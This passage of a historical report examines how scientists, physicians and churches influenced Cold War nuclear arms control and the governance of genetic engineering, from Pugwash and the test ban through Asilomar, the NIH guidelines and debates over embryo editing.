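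*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how the conferences worked. A small committee, usually meeting in London, chose the participants and invited them as individuals, so that nobody had to defend a government's position. The participants argued in private for three to five days and then published a statement of findings. National groups took the ideas back to their own countries, and smaller study groups met between conferences. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the organisation, said in 1967 that in Pugwash ideas "could be ventilated before they were taken up officially".

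Governments never left the scientists entirely alone. The Soviet Union at first hoped to use the meetings for propaganda, and China controlled its delegation closely. American participants also kept in touch with the White House at times, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, and the State Department once barred advisers to the US arms control agency from separate talks with Soviet scientists. These ties made participants' statements harder to trust, but they also gave the conversations their value, because a Soviet physicist could not have taken an argument to the Kremlin without being known there.

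Proof of influence is scarce because many of the papers remain secret. The main study of Pugwash's effect on Soviet policy is *Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. His *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023) describes a 1972 report he found in the archives of the Russian Academy of Sciences. In it Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet group, credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the test ban, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the treaty on missile defence. But Millionshchikov was asking the state to keep supporting his group, so he had good reason to overstate Pugwash's influence.

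### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had been stuck for years on how to detect underground tests. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which could record tremors without foreign staff. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. This proposal is the strongest link between Pugwash and the treaty, although the treaty did not use the stations.

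The talks still failed to produce a complete ban. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the Americans came down to seven, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported at the time. Private contacts may have made things worse. Khrushchev complained that Americans, including a scientific adviser, had led his side to believe that about three inspections would be enough. He had persuaded his colleagues to accept that number, and then felt the Americans had made a fool of him.

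The negotiators reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, so the treaty did not need black boxes. Barth, a historian of seismology, traces this limit to 1959, when American and Soviet experts failed to agree on how to detect small underground explosions. Detection technology therefore explains which tests the treaty covered better than Pugwash's influence does.

Fallout explains much of the demand for a test ban, and scientists did much to build that demand, mostly in public. Rotblat calculated that American officials had greatly understated the radioactivity from their tests, and the chemist Linus Pauling got 2,000 American scientists to sign an appeal against testing within two weeks in 1957, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. A US negotiator interviewed for ADST's oral history *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016)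 remembered big demonstrations in England by 1958 and pressure to stop at least the atmospheric tests. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive show that American officials worried about world opinion, their allies and the spread of the bomb.

Leaders affected the timing. Kennedy had favoured a ban since 1956, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments. The historian Allen Pietrobon (2016) gives some credit to another private channel, using White House recordings to show that Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, went to Khrushchev twice as Kennedy's emissary to get the talks moving. Scientists probably made an atmospheric ban more likely by making fallout a public issue, while Pugwash itself had a smaller part. The treaty easily passes the ten-year test, though testing continued underground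 for almost three more decades.

### The ABM Treaty

The case for Pugwash is stronger on missile defence. Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) shoot down incoming warheads, and in the early 1960s most people thought they were obviously good to have. Some American scientists and strategists disagreed. They argued that if one side could defend its cities, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. They also argued that in a crisis, a country with a partial defence would do better to strike first and then shoot down its rival's few surviving missiles, and that the rival would know this.

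Adler traces this reasoning from the American arms control community to Soviet negotiators. Some members of that community met around 1960 in a Harvard-MIT seminar that included the economist Thomas Schelling and Henry Kissinger, who negotiated with Moscow as Richard Nixon's adviser a decade later. Part of the community's influence in Washington therefore came from members who took office, much as Haas would expect.

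Soviet scientists had to be persuaded in person. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022), which retests Evangelista's evidence, describes how the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after informal talks with Americans. Soviet scientists had connections to the leadership, and at least one argued for limits against a Soviet military official at a 1967 conference. But in June 1967 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the same reasoning from President Johnson and his defence secretary at a summit in New Jersey. Within about three years, Soviet negotiators were proposing strict limits themselves. The 1972 treaty allowed each side two ABM sites, a limit later cut to one.

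The evidence doesn't include a record of scientists persuading a Soviet leader, and the 2022 study finds very little direct evidence of what advice the leaders received. It gives about equal odds to two explanations. Either the leaders had concluded that missile defence wouldn't work and gave up something they did not value, or they were still hopeful about it and the scientists' warnings tipped the decision. The study nevertheless calls the treaty a big win for unofficial diplomacy. One reader objected that even odds don't support so confident a label, which seems right. Another pointed out that anyone who picks Pugwash because it is famous for succeeding learns little about how such meetings usually turn out.

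American politics is another explanation for the treaty. Physicists such as Hans Bethe publicly attacked the American ABM system, residents near the proposed sites protested, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of blocking it. Nixon had good reason to trade away a programme that Congress might kill. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty succeeded because it served people who wanted disarmament, others who wanted stability and others who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. So the arms controllers' theory did not have to convince everybody. Cameron, a historian of missile defence, notes that the agreements of 1972 fitted Schelling's thinking well, but by 1985 Schelling was complaining that arms control had "gone off the tracks".

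Open Philanthropy, a funder interested in reducing catastrophic risks, commissioned a review of this literature and thought it made a fairly strong case for Pugwash's influence on both treaties. Kubbig (1998), using sources that others had not used systematically, concluded more cautiously that Pugwash was an important forum for communication but had clear limits. The evidence fits his conclusion better for the test ban. For the ABM Treaty, it is reasonable to believe that Pugwash helped Soviet officials understand an American idea sooner than they otherwise would have. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

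### Physicians, seismologists and Gorbachev

In 1980 two cardiologists, Bernard Lown of Harvard and Evgenii Chazov, who treated the Soviet leadership, founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. They argued that doctors could do almost nothing for survivors of a nuclear war, so prevention was the only treatment. Lown also pressed Soviet leaders to stop nuclear testing. The organisation won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

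In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. After several extensions, it lasted until February 1987. The Reagan administration kept testing, saying that it needed to and that nobody could verify a ban. Scientists tried to answer the objection about verification. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic instruments near each country's test site. Thomas Cochran, a physicist, led the American side, and Evgenii Velikhov, a fusion physicist close to Gorbachev, led the Soviet one. By July American seismologists were recording tremors in Kazakhstan. Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History* suggests that fusion physicists were so prominent in these contacts because they already knew one another. Fusion was the most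 open field of physics, since no one expected an early economic return from it.

The project had limits. When Soviet testing resumed, the authorities made the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions, and Washington did not stop testing until 1992, after Congress forced a pause. Still, a private group had placed foreign scientists with recording instruments beside a Soviet test site, even though Soviet negotiators in 1963 had refused to allow more than three inspections a year. In the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections by the American government.

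In April 1985, Soviet negotiators were refusing to cut offensive missiles unless Reagan gave up the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile shield. Jeremy Stone, the head of the Federation of American Scientists, told the Soviets that the cuts should come first, because American voters would lose interest in a shield once missiles were being cut. Gorbachev separated the issue of intermediate-range missiles from the shield in February 1987, shortly after the physicist Andrei Sakharov made a similar argument at a forum in Moscow.

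According to the publisher's account of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, many observers regard the activists' influence as negligible and credit Reagan with ending the Cold War. Gorbachev also had his own reasons, including a weak economy and, after April 1986, the Chernobyl disaster. Evangelista's explanation for the scientists' access is still convincing. Soviet leaders respected scientists and could act on their advice quickly, while American scientists had to compete with other lobbies but could draw on public protest. Because power was so concentrated, a Soviet leader could also reverse a decision just as quickly.

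### The American bishops and deterrence

Catholic bishops spoke to some 50 million American Catholics, many of them in the armed forces, but had no laboratory work to withhold and no seismographs to detect nuclear tests. In 1980 they set up a committee on war and peace under Joseph Bernardin, later Archbishop of Chicago. It consulted theologians, retired officials and serving members of the Reagan administration, including Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, and wrote three drafts. The bishops approved the final text of the pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace* on 3 May 1983 by 238 votes to 9.

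The bishops could see no situation in which starting a nuclear war, "on however restricted a scale", would be morally justified. NATO's policy at the time was to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe, and the bishops urged it to move rapidly to a no-first-use policy while building up other defences. They also ruled out attacks on cities, even in retaliation, and doubted that anybody could keep a nuclear war limited.

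In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the US Catholic bishops gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance", following a message from Pope John Paul II to the United Nations in 1982. They accepted it only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, at a level no higher than that purpose required, and as a step towards disarmament. Deterrence was a bluff if nobody could ever rightly fire the weapons, but otherwise the bishops needed to say when firing them would be justified. They stopped short of condemning every possible retaliation, so critics on either side could accuse them of evasion.

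The drafts show how the administration tried to change the text. In the autumn of 1982 William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, wrote to Bernardin that the second draft misrepresented American policy, and the letter reached the newspapers. The bishops had called for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons, which sounded like the popular campaign for a nuclear freeze. The third draft, of April 1983, changed "halt" to "curb". The administration publicly welcomed this draft, which embarrassed the drafters, and Bernardin denied that the two sides now agreed. The full assembly of bishops then voted to restore "halt".

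Other changes stayed in the final text, which records the administration's assurance that it did not target Soviet civilians as such. The bishops replied that American planners had found 60 military targets in Moscow alone, so striking them all would destroy the city whatever the planners intended. The Vatican had also held a meeting in January 1983 with bishops from western Europe, some of whom feared for NATO's defences. Afterwards the American bishops distinguished more carefully between moral principles, which bound Catholics, and judgements such as no first use, on which Catholics could disagree. The Vatican and the European bishops probably did more than the White House to soften the letter.

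Policy hardly changed after the letter, whatever its effect on Catholic opinion. NATO kept the option of first use, and the United States still has it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the day after the bishops' vote, but it had been debating one for months, and the Senate never agreed. Later that May, Congress released money for the MX, a new missile of the kind the bishops had criticised. In 1985 Congress capped the MX at 50 missiles, mainly because of arguments about cost and vulnerability.

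One effect of the bishops' debate may have been the opposite of what they wanted. Admiral James Watkins, the Catholic head of the US Navy, was uneasy about deterrence that relied on threatening slaughter, and the debate had made him more so. In February 1983 he helped persuade Reagan that defending people was morally better than avenging them, and Reagan announced his missile shield the next month. Reagan had wanted such a defence for years, so the bishops had little responsibility for it, but their language gave its supporters a moral case.

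### The nuclear taboo

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence can't fully explain this, because the United States did not use one in Korea or Vietnam against opponents that had none. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a norm against use developed after Hiroshima and came to restrain American leaders, who at first feared the political consequences of breaking it and later believed that civilised countries did not use such weapons. Protest movements, non-nuclear states and the United Nations all helped strengthen the norm. Kraft and colleagues say scientists contributed too, since Pugwash was an early forum for discussing the dangers of radiation.

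Her best evidence comes from officials who disliked the norm. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told the National Security Council that the government should try to break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. He would probably not have argued for this unless the distinction was getting in his way.

Sceptics answer that leaders had practical reasons for restraint: they feared Soviet retaliation, worried about allies, and often lacked good targets. Four physicists who studied the use of tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam for the Pentagon in 1966 advised against it on military grounds, arguing that American bases would be more vulnerable than the enemy if the other side replied in kind. They chose that argument partly because they thought the Pentagon would listen to it, so even in this case we can't tell whether the restraint came from morality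 or calculation. T. V. Paul, another political scientist, prefers to call non-use a tradition, which leaders keep up for the sake of reputation and could abandon. Surveys of what the public would tolerate have also supported the sceptics.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. It is much harder to say how much churches and scientists contributed to this, because many other groups also supported the norm against nuclear use, and anyone who overestimated the norm's strength would find out only when a weapon was used.

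### The 2017 treaty and arms control in 2026

In 2007 Australian members of the physicians' movement helped to launch the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, modeled on the campaign against land mines. The new campaign worked with the Red Cross and governments such as Austria's and Mexico's to shift the debate from strategy to what the weapons do to people. In July 2017 a United Nations conference adopted a treaty that bans the possession, use and threatened use of nuclear weapons. The treaty received 122 votes in favor, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. The campaign won that year's Nobel Peace Prize, and the treaty took effect in January 2021.

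The Holy See was unusual in that it could both preach about the treaty banning nuclear weapons and vote for it. In 2014 it submitted a paper questioning the morality of deterrence to a conference in Vienna, and in September 2017 it was among the first to sign and ratify the treaty. That November Pope Francis condemned possessing nuclear weapons as well as using them, which withdrew the conditional acceptance of deterrence that John Paul II and the American bishops had given. The Vatican probably made the treaty more respectable in Catholic countries, but Austria and its allies would have had their majority anyway.

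None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and neither they nor any NATO member has joined the treaty. More than 70 states are now parties, which is past Finnemore and Sikkink's rough tipping point of a third of states, but none of the states that would have to change their conduct has joined. The treaty has given some banks and pension funds a reason not to invest in companies that make the weapons. It can't meet the ten-year test before 2027.

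The treaty between the United States and Russia on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, leaving the two largest arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in about half a century. The world has roughly 12,000 warheads, down from some 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but China is adding to its arsenal.

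In 2023, Evangelista asked whether the old coalition of Russian, American and European scientists could revive after the invasion of Ukraine. He was also unsure that the method would work with China. American and Chinese scientists meet often, so contact between arms control specialists is less special than it was in 1957, and he did not know whether Chinese scientists have the access to leaders that Soviet scientists had.

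The ban on atmospheric tests still holds, and some of the seismologists' work is still in use. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never come into force, because the United States, China and other countries have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. But the treaty's monitoring network of about 300 stations around the world is running, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

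## Archives on genetic engineering: the Asilomar meeting, its rules and its limits

The molecular biologists who began to worry about gene splicing in the early 1970s could start by limiting their own experiments, because only a few laboratories knew the technique and nobody was yet selling products made with it. Physicists who wanted limits on the bomb, by contrast, had to persuade governments to give something up.

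### From one experiment to a general pause

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course about her plan to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later described the moment as a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (quoted in Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

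Berg saw no real danger at first. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how he shelved the work that winter after consulting colleagues. In 1972 Mertz found a simple way of joining DNA from different sources, made the hybrid molecules, and sterilised them instead of putting them into bacteria. When Berg had his staff's blood tested, everyone had antibodies to SV40, though nobody was ill. Not all virologists shared his caution. At a meeting on laboratory hazards in 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that a cure for cancer might justify even five or ten deaths.

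That year Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria would copy spliced DNA. Colleagues who heard the news at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria can copy. The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging potential risks and had few data. They asked colleagues only to think carefully before splicing other animal DNA, which left much of the field free to continue.

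They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biology, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause, despite many protests. Nobody was checking, so the evidence for this is mainly the word of those who took part.

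### Who came to Asilomar, and what they left out

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, counted 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 came from abroad and 21 were journalists. The organisers mostly invited people who worked with spliced DNA, planned to, or knew something about its hazards, and did not seek official government representatives. Sundaram counts a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist. The organisers recorded the sessions but wanted the academy to forbid copying of the tapes.

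David Baltimore, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), opened the meeting by excluding human genetic engineering and military uses from discussion. According to Yi, an organiser had earlier consulted Ethan Signer, another MIT biologist, who proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research. The organisers did not invite him. Leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while secretly starting a programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons.

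Working groups had drafted papers beforehand, and the organisers wrote a provisional statement at the end of the third day. The night before the vote, lawyers told the scientists that they could face expensive lawsuits if an experiment made someone ill. The next morning participants argued over the text section by section and voted by show of hands. They agreed almost unanimously that most of the work should resume, with safeguards.

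### Matching the containment to the risk

Under the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), a scientist first estimated how dangerous a new organism might be, based on the source of its DNA and what that DNA might do. The estimate determined which of four levels of containment the laboratory had to use.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example of work at this level |
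|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for work that makes sprays | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves; filtered vacuum lines; air pressure that draws air inwards; weakened host bacteria | Copying genes from animal viruses, or random pieces of mammal DNA |
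| High | Airlocks; showers on leaving; treated waste; host bacteria proven unable to spread | Giving a highly virulent human pathogen resistance to more antibiotics |

The weakened bacteria were the new idea. Cabinets and airlocks can fail, but bacteria that cannot survive outside the laboratory should do little harm if they escape. Scientists at the meeting began designing such strains in unscheduled workshops, and participants agreed to share them freely. The statement also warned investigators to test a "disarmed" strain before trusting it.

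Participants still wanted to defer some experiments whatever the level of containment, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. The statement described its risk estimates as provisional and partly intuitive, and called for research to replace them. Scientists could therefore accept strict rules in 1975, expecting them to be loosened later.

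The organisers dropped a section on who would check compliance, because the conference had not discussed it, and attached a possible model to their report instead.

### The NIH guidelines of 1976

An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules and spent most of 1975 turning them into detailed guidelines. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, the agency's director, recalls that the committee chairman telephoned in December to announce that the country had its rules. Fredrickson told him he wanted a public hearing, and the chairman went back to his colleagues disappointed.

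The hearing took place in February 1976, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the guidelines on 23 June. Asilomar's four levels of containment became P1 to P4, with a separate scale for how disabled the host bacteria had to be. The guidelines covered the NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors (National Institutes of Health, 1976). Other federal research agencies soon applied them too, but the guidelines did not bind companies. Because they were conditions of funding, a university that ignored them risked losing its grants rather than being prosecuted.

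Fredrickson writes that by then the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". The voluntary phase had lasted less than two years, including seven months when experiments stopped outright, and nobody knows how much longer scientists would have waited.

### Cambridge and Congress

On the evening the guidelines came out, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing about the gene splicing being done at Harvard and MIT. "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein," he told reporters, according to TIME's *Doomsday*. The universities agreed to pause work at the P3 level while a citizens' board of eight studied the question. Its members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor in the heating-oil business, and Sheldon Krimsky, who later wrote one of the main histories of the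 controversy.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes the Cambridge board meeting twice a week through the autumn to hear scientists explain their work and debate its safety. In February 1977 the city passed an ordinance that let the work go ahead under the federal rules but also required a local biohazards committee and regular inspections. Other towns, including Ann Arbor, Princeton and Berkeley, held similar debates. Cambridge then became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so its strict rule did not drive the industry away. The rule may have helped, since companies could tell their neighbours that the city had already approved the work.

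The outcome gives each side of the argument about Asilomar some support. Residents with no stake in the research reached conclusions close to the biologists' proposals, which suggests that the proposals were reasonable. But the residents also managed to understand the subject, though the organisers of Asilomar had seen no need to include people like them.

In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research. Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored the most ambitious, which would have created a national commission. Scientists lobbied hard against it, and Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that the bill died in a House committee partly because two of its senior members disliked each other. The New York legislature passed a restrictive bill, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it after lobbying by Norton Zinder,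 who had signed the 1974 letter.

### How the rules loosened

Fredrickson admits that the guidelines needed revising within six months. Their drafters had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could cause an epidemic. NIH had also failed to include a procedure for changing the rules. The revision took two more years and involved several hearings and 170 letters of comment. Opponents also filed two lawsuits to try to stop research.

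The new rules took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others, returned responsibility to universities, and could be abolished if they became unnecessary. In return, the government put more members of the public on the committee that oversaw them.

Several findings had reduced the fear. NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli*, in experiments that one of the lawsuits had tried to block, and found that the bacteria hardly ever infected mice. Biologists also found that animal genes contain long interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium with a stray animal gene would rarely make a working protein from it. In 1981 Baltimore proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code, but the committee kept them binding on grantees and relaxed them further.

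Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, reported that millions of experiments had been done without documented harm to public health, and that most were by then unregulated. The framework was still in force nearly forty years after its first version, when Tennessee Tech's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2014) stated that compliance was mandatory for every institution with NIH funding for such work.

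The guidelines therefore pass the ten-year test. The biologists most clearly influenced the form of the rules. Without their 1974 letter, Congress or the cities would probably have acted eventually, perhaps after an accident or a scare, and a statute would have been harder to relax as evidence came in. A country could also regulate the work without copying Asilomar, as Britain did. A government working party there reported a month before the meeting, and British officials chose a looser system of case-by-case advice.

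### Why scientists complied

NIH paid for much of the world's molecular biology, including some in Europe, and the same few hundred people reviewed one another's grants and papers. A laboratory that ignored the pause would have found it difficult to publish or get funded. The pause was short and covered only some experiments, and those who waited could expect to resume under rules they had helped to write. After 1975 the threat of legislation gave them a further reason to comply. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) takes the first guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. That seems fair only if the account includes the roles of NIH and Congress.

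Commercial competition soon tested the arrangement. In early 1977 a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, that NIH had approved but not yet certified. Yi reports that the laboratory learned of the breach on 4 February and kept working with the clones for weeks before destroying them. An observer in a neighbouring laboratory found it "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

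The guidelines still affected a company they did not bind. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, wanted to make human insulin in bacteria. Copying the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory, so the company had chemists build an artificial gene, which the rules did not cover. One of the chemists later said the controversy had changed the plan. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, found that most industries had decided to comply voluntarily. Companies had reason to comply, since a scandal could have brought back the bills.

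### Did the scientists turn a moral question into a technical one?

Critics think the meeting succeeded at the wrong task. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists kept control by narrowing the question, and that they did so again when the rules were loosened. In her account, experts at meetings from 1976 to 1978 concentrated on whether *E. coli* K-12 could start an epidemic, concluded that it could not, and applied that answer to gene splicing in general, including its dangers to laboratory workers and its use with other organisms.

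*CRISPR Democracy*, by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *Issues in Science and Technology*, criticizes Asilomar on democratic grounds. It argues that biologists narrowed the debate to the risks they knew best, and that everyone else then had to defer to them. It quotes Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." It traces the later fights over genetically modified crops to the questions that Asilomar excluded, such as ecology, patents and the power of companies. Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) adds that the meeting's real legacy is the idea of scientific self-regulation rather than any specific rule.

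Green (2021) writes in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that biologists called the conference because demands for public participation frightened them, and he quotes a judgement that self-interest was more evident there than altruism. The dates don't support the first claim. Pollack, Berg and their colleagues raised the alarm among themselves from 1971, newspapers paid little attention until the conference was over, and Kennedy held his first hearing two months later. Some radical scientists, including Signer, were already asking for a wider debate, but the biologists faced little outside pressure in 1974. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) makes the point about motive more carefully, saying that the scientists publicly announced their own restraint before anyone else could impose it.

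Berg and Maxine Singer, another of the organisers, replied to the complaint about the agenda that they had deliberately left out the ethical and legal questions because time was short, public health was the urgent matter and applications were too speculative to discuss. They also thought that openness had helped, because officials who trusted scientists were willing to loosen the rules as knowledge improved.

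This is a good answer on human genetic engineering. In 1975 nobody could alter a human embryo's genes, and a three-day conference that took on eugenics would probably have settled nothing. The answer is weaker on commerce. In May 1974 the *New York Times* had reported that bacteria might make insulin, and that November Stanford applied for a patent on the technique. Cohen, one of the inventors, had signed the letter calling for a pause. Yi shows that Berg knew about the patent application before the conference and worried that publicity would derail the talks on safety. When a colleague asked Cohen about the application at Asilomar, he refused to discuss it.

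The claim about modified crops is harder to judge. European opposition grew in the late 1990s, just after the mad cow crisis had led people to distrust official assurances about food. A broader agenda at Asilomar in 1975 would not have prevented that distrust, but it might have produced rules for releasing modified organisms outdoors before companies wanted to do it.

### The churches' route through the White House

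Five years after Asilomar, religious leaders took up some of the questions the meeting had left out. On 16 June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that an inventor could patent a living bacterium. Four days later the general secretaries of the National Council of Churches, the Synagogue Council of America and the United States Catholic Conference wrote to President Carter. They asked who would decide what was good for people as scientists engineered new forms of life, and who would benefit or suffer. They warned of the temptation to "play God" and asked the government to let a broad range of citizens consider the matter.

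Carter already had a commission on medical ethics, chaired by the lawyer Morris Abram, and it took up the subject that year. The commissioners asked the three bodies to explain what their traditions objected to. The theologians who replied found no religious ground for forbidding gene splicing as such. The commission's report, *Splicing Life* (November 1982), treated "playing God" as a warning about responsibility rather than a reason for prohibition. It also distinguished treating a patient's own body cells from altering the germline (eggs, sperm and embryos), which would pass the changes on to descendants. It recommended continuing public oversight that went beyond laboratory safety.

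NIH's committee on gene splicing responded in 1983 by forming a group on human gene therapy, with ethicists and lawyers as well as scientists. By 1985 the group had published the questions that any proposed trial had to answer, and had said it would not consider changes to the germline for the time being. The agency reviewed such trials in public until 2019. Each step from the churches' letter to the committee is documented, so the churches have a better claim to influence here than with the Harvester judgment. Their letter brought the subject to a body that could act on it, though others wrote the rules. The commission might have taken up the subject anyway, since in October 1980 the press revealed that Martin Cline, an American doctor, had tried gene therapy on two patients without approval.

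The next appeal went further but achieved less. In June 1983 more than fifty religious leaders, from Catholic bishops to the evangelical preacher Jerry Falwell, joined several scientists in declaring that nobody should try to engineer traits into the human germline. The organiser was Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who had disrupted an academy forum in 1977 with protesters chanting "we will not be cloned". Congress passed no such ban. Christian leaders were not united on the question either. That October Pope John Paul II told doctors that strictly therapeutic changes to chromosomes could in principle be desirable. After the appeal, the NIH group refused to consider germline proposals, but most scientists at the time already thought such changes unsafe.

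In 1995 leaders from some 80 faiths and denominations opposed patents on human genes and genetically engineered animals, arguing that both were God's creations. Berg and Singer replied that companies would not develop treatments without patents. In 2013, after a suit by medical societies, researchers and patients, the Supreme Court ruled that naturally occurring human genes cannot be patented because they are products of nature, a secular argument similar to the churches'.

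### Editing embryos

By 2015 CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of cutting DNA, had made editing human embryos practical rather than speculative. In March of that year Berg, Baltimore and others called for a halt to using it on the germline in patients. The American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington that December, and its organisers said that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had dealt with safety and there was broad public agreement.

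In 2017 the American academies changed their position, accepting in a report that trials might one day go ahead under strict conditions, which did not include public agreement. At the second summit, in Hong Kong in 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had already edited embryos that became twin girls. In 2019 Berg and 17 others called in *Nature* for a moratorium of fixed length, but Baltimore thought the word "moratorium" too rigid. An international commission set up by the American academies and Britain's Royal Society found in 2020 that the technique was not ready, and suggested limiting any first use to serious diseases caused by a single gene. The third summit, in London in 2023, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time".

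In May 2025 two scientific societies, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, joined an industry body, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, in asking for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. They had a commercial reason as well as a principled one, because their members mostly treat existing patients and a scandal over edited babies could harm that business. Yet investors backed companies formed to edit embryos that same year. Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and Manhattan Genomics announced similar aims.

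NIH could enforce the 1976 guidelines because laboratories needed its money. Since 1996 Congress has barred the agency from funding research that destroys human embryos, so it has few grants to withhold from anyone editing embryos. Fertility clinics operate in most countries, and a rich investor can replace a public funder. Control therefore depends more on national laws, which vary widely.

### The anniversary and mirror bacteria

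In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the synthetic biologist Drew Endy held a meeting at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the original. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* puts attendance at 300, from six continents, and this time the agenda included biological weapons. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that Campos told them people remember 1975 in three competing ways: as a model of responsibility, a needless interruption of good science, or an elite's attempt to avoid regulation. A participant from GMWatch, a group critical of genetic engineering, was unimpressed, having met scientists who wanted to "move as fast as possible" and found sessions that dealt with public relations instead of why the public had lost trust. Shobita Parthasarathy suggested that the original meeting had made it harder for scientists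 to take the concerns of the rest of the world seriously, in an editorial summarised in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025).

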